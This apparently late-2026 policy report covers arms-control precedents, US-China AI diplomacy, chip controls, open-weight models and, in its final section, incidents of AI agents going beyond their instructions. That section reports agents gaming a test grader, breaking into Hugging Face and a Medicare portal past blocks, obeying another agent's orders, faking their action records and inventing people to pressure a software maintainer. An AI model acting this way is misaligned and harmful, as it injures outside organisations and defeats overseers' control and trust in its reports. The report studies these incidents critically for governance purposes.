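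### How states have treated arms control

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed this in 1993 and let the IAEA investigate. Inspectors visited the sites, interviewed staff and compared years of production records with the uranium that remained. They found no sign that the government had withheld any material.

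Inspectors succeeded in South Africa largely because the government wanted them to. The Cold War was over and white minority rule was ending, so the country's leaders had little use for the bombs. The United States and China, by contrast, both want more powerful AI. Inspectors could also weigh the uranium, whereas a government that surrendered every server holding a model could keep a copy on a drive.

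Iraq under Saddam Hussein belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the IAEA visit the sites it had declared. Meanwhile, its scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at a complex the inspectors visited. The IAEA learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to give inspectors far more access. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that accept it.

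An AI inspectorate that checked only declared data centres would repeat the IAEA's original mistake of inspecting only declared nuclear sites. It would also lack one of the IAEA's best tools, swabbing surfaces for uranium particles, because chips leave no comparable trace. Nobody can force China or the United States to grant the access that Iraq had to give after its defeat.

In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors noticed a problem within months. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but laboratory analysis suggested that it had done so several times. It refused to let the IAEA visit two suspected waste sites. A deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production from 1994 to 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

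In terms of the earlier inequality, detection was likely, but the penalty was too small to change the government's mind. Sanctions could hurt China or the United States more than they hurt isolated North Korea, since both depend heavily on trade, but they would also hurt the country that imposed them, which makes the threat less believable. An eight-year freeze was a substantial delay for a weapons programme, and a similar delay would cover several generations of AI models.

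The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 without any provision for inspections. After signing it, the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Anthrax from a military plant killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and officials blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

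Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI than nuclear weapons are, because a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines or weapons, just as a data centre can use the same chips for customers or a forbidden training run. But a large AI project needs much more electricity than a germ laboratory, so a secret one would be easier to find if the cap were high enough that only large projects could exceed it. The defector's disclosures also support the case for whistleblowers, though they came after the programme had been violating the convention for well over a decade.

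American and Soviet leaders accepted much more intrusive inspection under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each let the other's inspectors watch the destruction and keep a permanent team outside one of its missile plants. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019.

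The INF Treaty is the best evidence that hostile powers will let inspectors in and give up something valuable. But the missiles it banned earned no money, were easy to count, and made up only a small part of either arsenal. Hiding a few would not have won either side the Cold War. AI chips, by contrast, earn billions of dollars, and the winner of a race to superintelligence might leave its rival no time to respond.

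### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" a day later. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) notes that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The State Council's name for the dialogue does not include it. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but a treaty limiting superintelligence would require them to agree on much more.

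The United States and China can exchange views on AI without either country slowing its development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology.

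Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently. Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent described an agreement about weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

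Xi's wording covers all AI but commits China to nothing specific. Bessent's is narrower and closer to a rule, and it extends what President Biden and Xi said in 2024 about keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it is an American official's account of a conversation, and an outsider would struggle to check whether a Chinese or American officer, rather than an AI, had made a decision. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the outcome in grander terms than the Xinhua report or Bessent's remarks support.

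Even simple promises between the United States and China have had mixed results, though shipments of crops such as soybeans and sorghum are easy to count. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it promised. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks Xi's aim at the summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

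Talking could still be useful. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", which he considers modest and pragmatic but vital. If each government improved its own safety measures and shared some of what it learned, neither would have to trust the other with its secrets. A working channel for reporting incidents would also let officials practise giving each other bad news, which a treaty would routinely require.

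### What Chinese officials and companies want

Chinese officials tend to support human control of AI and oppose limits that would preserve an American lead. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. The proposal suggests that China might accept international rules if it helped write them, but Li did not offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

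Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Like the signatories of the White House accord, they promised to test their models and manage the risks, but did not promise to stop at any level of ability. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that matching human intelligence was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained about the American ban on exporting advanced chips when he discussed his company's difficulties in 2024.

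### Chip controls and the ways around them

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, limiting Chinese AI without China's consent. The restrictions also give some idea of how well a treaty could track chips when buyers want to avoid notice.

Buyers have smuggled AI chips using shell companies, false customs papers and dealers in other countries. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that illegally exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The central estimate is less than 1% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count, but that many chips would fill 14 sites of the smallest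 size that satellites can detect.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop this. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

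The American government has been inconsistent about its own limit. Trump put off tougher controls before the summit, telling reporters he did not want to insult China just before arriving, and Bessent complained about delays at the Commerce Department. Trump has also suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that the controls are negotiable.

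Export controls can help an agreement by keeping China further behind, which gives American developers more room to be cautious. But they also push China to make its own chips, in factories that an inspectorate built around TSMC would not cover. And they give Chinese leaders reason to suspect that any proposed limit is another attempt to hold them back. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, since inspectors could then see how China used the chips.

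### Enforcing restraint by threat

States might restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a country that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would sabotage the project rather than risk domination. If both countries expected this, neither would gain by trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They say they are analysing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, and are not advocating attacks.

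Relying on the threat of sabotage would avoid several of the treaty's problems. The countries would not have to agree on a definition or admit inspectors, and neither could veto the other's response. The threat would also provide the credible penalty that was missing in North Korea's case, because a country that expected to lose its data centres would gain nothing by breaking the limit. Sabotage could therefore help enforce a treaty as well as replace one.

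But a threat of sabotage works only under demanding conditions. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that each country needs red lines that the other understands and both can monitor, along with the ability and the will to attack. Each project must also be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing its models, yet open enough for a rival government to watch and damage it, and nobody can adjust security that precisely. Anthropic has delayed training its next frontier model partly to protect its models from theft, and each such improvement in security makes covert sabotage harder.

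Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is the risk of escalation. For example, China might retaliate for a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre by attacking an American power station. They also point out that if projects became very hard to sabotage, only missile strikes would be left. A government might then have to choose between starting a war and letting its rival finish the training run.

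Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes delayed them but did not end them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting far more money and people into the secret programme that the IAEA later failed to detect. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. An attack on a data centre might similarly lead a government to hide the next one or divide it among many sites.

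Governments could also mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. AI agents have already attacked an outside company without anyone telling them to. If American AI agents damaged a Chinese research project, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the American government had ordered it. The incident channel could help if China believed the explanation.

Deterrence depends on having something to attack. A government can disable a data centre while it is training a model, but once the model is trained, its owner can copy it to other countries in hours.

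## Published models that no institution can recall

Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the model's weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds. Once people have downloaded them, no government, court or company board can recall the copies, even if the developer wants to obey.

### What a developer gives up

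Customers of a closed model usually send it requests over the internet and never hold a copy, so the developer can cut them off. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If Anthropic had published the models' weights, it could only have asked people to delete their copies.

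A developer that publishes a model's weights also permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users or repair a safeguard that turns out to be weak, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, and AISI says refusals of harmful requests are often easy to remove. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, conclude that current governance frameworks are not equipped for these risks.

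The developer also stops receiving information about how its model is used once people run their own copies. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. If the hackers were running their own copies, DeepSeek had no way to notice the attacks and could not have reported them, even if a law had required it to.

Publishing a model makes one part of an inspector's job easier, because anyone can then measure its perplexity. Inspectors would quickly catch a developer that published a model above an agreed limit, but by then they could not enforce the limit on that model.

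### How far open models trail closed ones

The leading open models are Chinese and include GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Mistral, a French company, is the closest equivalent outside the United States and China, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. OpenAI and Google publish some models but keep their strongest ones closed.

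Epoch AI and AISI have both measured the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its more recent results.

| Measured by | Published | What the models did | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Many kinds of test, combined in one index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The same index | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
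| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |

For the May estimate, Epoch took the best open model available on each day from January to late May and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5). Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew from four months to six.

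The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also notes that tests could overstate the gap, since researchers often run open models through outside providers that may degrade them.

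AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap on its tests had narrowed. But AISI does not claim that open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later joint British and American evaluation found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

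### A limit that binds only closed developers

Suppose a limit takes effect on 1 January, and closed developers stop at that level while open developers carry on as before. An open model would reach the limit around 1 May if open models lag closed ones by four months, around 1 July if they lag by six, and around 1 September if they lag by eight. After that, the limit would restrain only the companies that obey it.

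A closed developer held back for the full 90 days of Amodei's proposed waiting period would still be about a month ahead of the best open model. A second 90-day delay would put it behind, unless it had rebuilt its lead in between.

This calculation assumes that open developers would keep their pace without a closed frontier to follow, but they might not. Many developers use distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. If open developers depend on distillation, they could use it to reach the limit while the closed models stayed on sale, but they would then have no better model to copy. Four months might therefore be a fair estimate of when they would reach the limit, but it may not reliably predict when they would pass it.

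They may also run short of chips, which American export controls make harder for Chinese companies to buy. Withers (2024) expected in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might widen the lag. So far the effect seems small. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the model came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but a large difference would remain even if it were considerably too high.

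The low figure for Kimi K2.5 is also a problem for lawmakers, because it falls below the 10²⁵ operations at which the European AI Act presumes systemic risk, and far below the 10²⁶ in the proposed FRONTIER Act. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10²⁴, is also just under the European threshold. A legal threshold based on computing power could therefore miss some of the strongest open models, even in countries where their developers have to obey the law.

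### The case for publishing

The Commerce Department's June directive is also a good argument for open models, because one government used it to cut off every customer in the world from two models. A hospital in Denmark that had built its records system on Fable 5 would have lost the model that day, while a hospital running a downloaded model would have been unaffected.

In July 2026, more than 230 companies and organisations made the general case for open-weight models in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories include Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They warn that relying on a few closed models would give a few providers control of critical technology, and that a failure at any one of them could affect everyone who depends on it. They argue that outside researchers can find flaws in open models that a closed company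 might miss or hide, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace.

Many of the signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Microsoft rents out computers, and its chief executive wants open models to thrive beside closed ones. But the claim about defenders has some support. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

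The libertarian Cato Institute worries more about governments than about companies. Its *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models can keep a government from controlling access to important information and services. Smaller countries have a related reason to want open models, which they can use to build their own. Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have each built national language models wholly or partly on Mistral's. Such countries still depend on a foreign developer for the next version, and Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* cautions that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically.

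Publishing weights spreads power less evenly than its advocates suggest, because running a large model takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has at least two trillion parameters, which fill at least 2,000 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. Holding that much in memory takes 25 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $780,000. A university could perhaps afford the hardware for one copy, while a company with 100,000 such chips could run 4,000. If a published model were superintelligent, the richest companies and states would still be able to run far more copies than anyone else.

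### The case for a threshold

Few critics want to ban open models altogether. Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argued that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

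A rule of this kind would let developers publish any model below a measured level of ability and require proof of safety above it. The strongest reason for it is that wrongly holding back a harmless model only delays its use by some months, while nobody can undo the release of a dangerous one. Waiting also gives defenders time. AISI treats the lag as time for organisations to use the best closed models to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

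The people who set the threshold would gain some of the power that the letter's signatories fear. An official could protect a domestic company by calling a foreign competitor's model dangerous, or deny citizens a tool that the army already uses. American courts might also object. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections in case they do.

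Dean Ball of OpenAI instead argues that open models discourage investment in better ones and are therefore "inherently decelerationist". OpenAI signed the July letter despite his objection. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. If he is right, publishing models would help slow frontier development, which OpenAI's leaders say they want.

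### Whether open developers obey

An institution can still direct a developer before it publishes a model, and China's government has begun to do so. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the thresholds for models include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters and a ranking in the world's top ten. The commerce ministry said the controls would help ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Exporters of the listed technologies had to start registering immediately, before the rules were final. ChinaTalk could find no precedent for this requirement, as it reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

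Chinese companies responded within weeks. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Removing an ability gives more protection than training a model to refuse, because a user then has to teach the model something it never learned. The founder of a Chinese AI safety firm told them that this approach was still "not perfect".

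This is some of the better evidence that open developers will restrain themselves when a state wants them to, though Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons to keep its best model private. It does not show that they would obey an international limit. Charles Li, an analyst who follows Chinese hacking, says Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets, so it may want to keep them from foreigners while developing them at home. The draft also promises easier, sometimes automatic, licensing for open-source technology. Beijing therefore seems to want a say over publication, and may well keep allowing most of it.

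The US government has less influence over the leading open models because their developers are in China. A contributor to Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow Chinese progress and would push other countries towards Chinese models.

### Clouds, hosting sites and users

Once a model is published, institutions have to act on whoever stores or runs the copies. Most organisations would rather rent 25 advanced chips than buy them, so cloud providers are the most useful place to apply a rule. A provider knows who its customers are, can watch for abuse, and can stop running a model when a government orders it to. Airbnb runs Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. An American regulator could therefore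 restrict Airbnb's use of a Chinese model without Beijing's help.

The American government has so far used little of this power. In November officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but they had not restricted that use. Lawfare reported in September that people were also discussing liability for companies that host such models. Customers could avoid a strict American provider by renting from one in another country, as Chinese companies have done with chips.

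Cloud providers also have less control as models become more efficient. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A capability that first needs a data centre may soon run on a home computer, where no cloud provider can see it.

Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a file in minutes. That would prevent some casual misuse, and it would help most in the first hours after a mistaken release. But anyone who already had the file could post it elsewhere, and many people can download a popular model before a regulator finishes testing it.

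Legislators could instead make users pay for the harm they cause with an open model. A large company would take this seriously because it has assets to lose and could not easily hide. Liability would do less to deter a criminal gang, which already expects punishment if the police find it, or a foreign army, which has no reason to fear a civil suit. It would also do little about a superintelligent model that escaped its user's control, because a careless user could cause far more damage than any court could make him pay for.

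## AI agents that went beyond their instructions

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can watch the model, restrict it and switch it off, but may still find that the model has done something nobody told it to do. This happened in the summer of 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. In each case, control failed at the last link in the chain of authority, between the people running an AI system and the system itself.

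### Error, score-seeking and defiance

Suppose an accountant tells an AI agent to balance the books without opening the payroll file, and the agent opens it anyway. It might have done so for very different reasons.

| Reason | What happened | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent did not realise that this was the payroll file, or that the ban covered it | Clearer instructions |
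| Score-seeking | The agent knew about the ban, but could not balance the books without the file, and its training had rewarded balanced books | Training that rewards stopping and asking |
| Defiance | The agent rejected the accountant's right to forbid it, or had an aim of its own, and resisted correction | Limits that hold whatever the agent wants |

Researchers call score-seeking "reward hacking". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls such unauthorized conduct "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants wishes in ways the wisher never intended.

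The accountant loses the same amount of privacy in all three cases. But if a company mistakes an agent's defiance for an error, it will rewrite its instructions and the problem will recur.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI restarted a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym, launching tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. Each had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. By the next day some agents had found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 eventually used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which reached the company's servers on 11 July. Roughly 95% of the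 agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

People at the two companies pieced the events together slowly. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission |
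| From 5 July | OpenAI's security staff investigated an outage that agents had caused, and cleared the earlier board without grasping what it was |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to agents inside its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected those agents with the attack on Hugging Face |
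| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know whose agents had carried it out, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either, and it had missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The leaders who handled the July outage had not understood the significance of what their colleagues saw in May.

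### What the agents were after

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these were impossible by the permitted route. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. However, some had read a research paper about the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained each code.

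Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's grader worked, so that they could fool it and pass. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for test solutions to copy. The evidence is consistent with both accounts. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions. The main motive was understanding the grader for about 60 and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them closely.

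The agents gained nothing by this, because OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the code. They could have passed days earlier by submitting the codes they already had.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits, so error does not explain the attack. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Some refused to take part. When one agent asked whether it should email a researcher for access to private data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. But at the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined in. In about 1,300 records of agents' work, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that did.

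Score-seeking is a better explanation, but it doesn't account for everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One agent had decided not to harm a real company's systems, but then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no right to give orders. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes that the habit of cooperating spread to agents that should have worked alone. A developer therefore has to teach a system to follow orders, and also whose orders to follow.

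The investigators found much less evidence of defiance. About 7% of the agents faked small parts of the record of their own actions, but their written reasoning was about deceiving the automated grader and rarely mentioned hiding from people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

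This is weaker reassurance than it sounds. The AI agents that helped Wijk and colleagues analyse the records ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the agents that had joined the attack. The investigators did not catch their helpers lying, but were not confident that they would have. Their mandate also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR, where two of the three investigators work, thinks a full inquiry should cover both questions and ask whether a developer's planned remedies address the causes.

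### The British test

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system where agents were taking a hacking test. They stopped the test within about an hour of discovering the problem. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs involving seven models. In ten of the runs, or about 8%, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without permission.

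In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases agents failed only because people were vigilant.

The average of 8% hides a large difference between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
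|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI had given the agents access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since it assumed that models trained to behave well would not need that instruction. A few of these cases may therefore be partly due to error. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to succeed as intended.

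Because of these conditions, the 8% can't be applied to ordinary use, such as asking a chatbot to plan a holiday, where the task is not near-impossible hacking and the filters are on. The figure is also uncertain for the test itself. If the runs were independent, the usual statistical methods would put the true rate under the same conditions between about 4% and 14%. But they were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI also cannot say when the agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real. If an agent mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, its actions are weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew were real.

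The test shows that an agent can start deceiving strangers without anyone telling it to. To find out how often this happens in normal use, a regulator would need a large sample of that use with the filters on.

### The Medicare portal

Before either of these incidents, an OpenAI agent broke into a government system while doing much more ordinary work. On 18 June, the agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks and read both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent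 had seen patients' records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

This was another internal evaluation, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. But its task was to look up health statistics, so a company can't avoid the problem just by taking more care with hacking tests. The agent was most likely trying to raise its score, since OpenAI says its models were trying to look up answers. OpenAI has not published the agent's reasoning, so error is harder to rule out than in the Hugging Face case.

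Afterwards, people took 14 weeks to tell the Australian public:

- OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened, during a review of "billions" of runs.
- OpenAI waited another four weeks, until 10 September, to tell the Australian government. It did so by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws.
- Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI had sent it.
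- Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew most of this timeline from documents the government tabled in parliament. Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI could have raised the matter at that meeting, though it is unclear whether Altman knew about it.

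The government also failed, because its own systems had not detected the breach, and Albanese asked investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia might never have known about the breach if OpenAI had not reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack.

Altman declined to attend a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI's response "was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He promised that OpenAI would notify victims immediately, even with partial information, and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was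 voluntary for now.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says he plans to introduce a law in 2027 with compulsory reporting and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. The review recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which also notes that the government did not publish the review's findings. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing harm. The offence would punish the company, because a court has no useful way to punish an agent.

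### Whether abler systems will obey

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, expects people to remain in charge of superintelligent machines. He says managers already direct employees smarter than themselves. He thinks developers should build systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within limits set by their design. In his view, machines would have no drive to dominate anyone unless somebody built it into them.

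Others expect AI to become less obedient as it becomes more capable. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with LeCun, points out that few examples exist of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, writes in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". That could be true if later agents hide their actions better than the July agents, which tried to erase earlier parts of their records and apparently failed.

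Several findings support LeCun's position. The agents showed little sign of wanting power for its own sake. After the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. It had not used them in the July tests, and it had not run the monitors that read agents' reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is a little optimistic, because OpenAI now knew what to look for.

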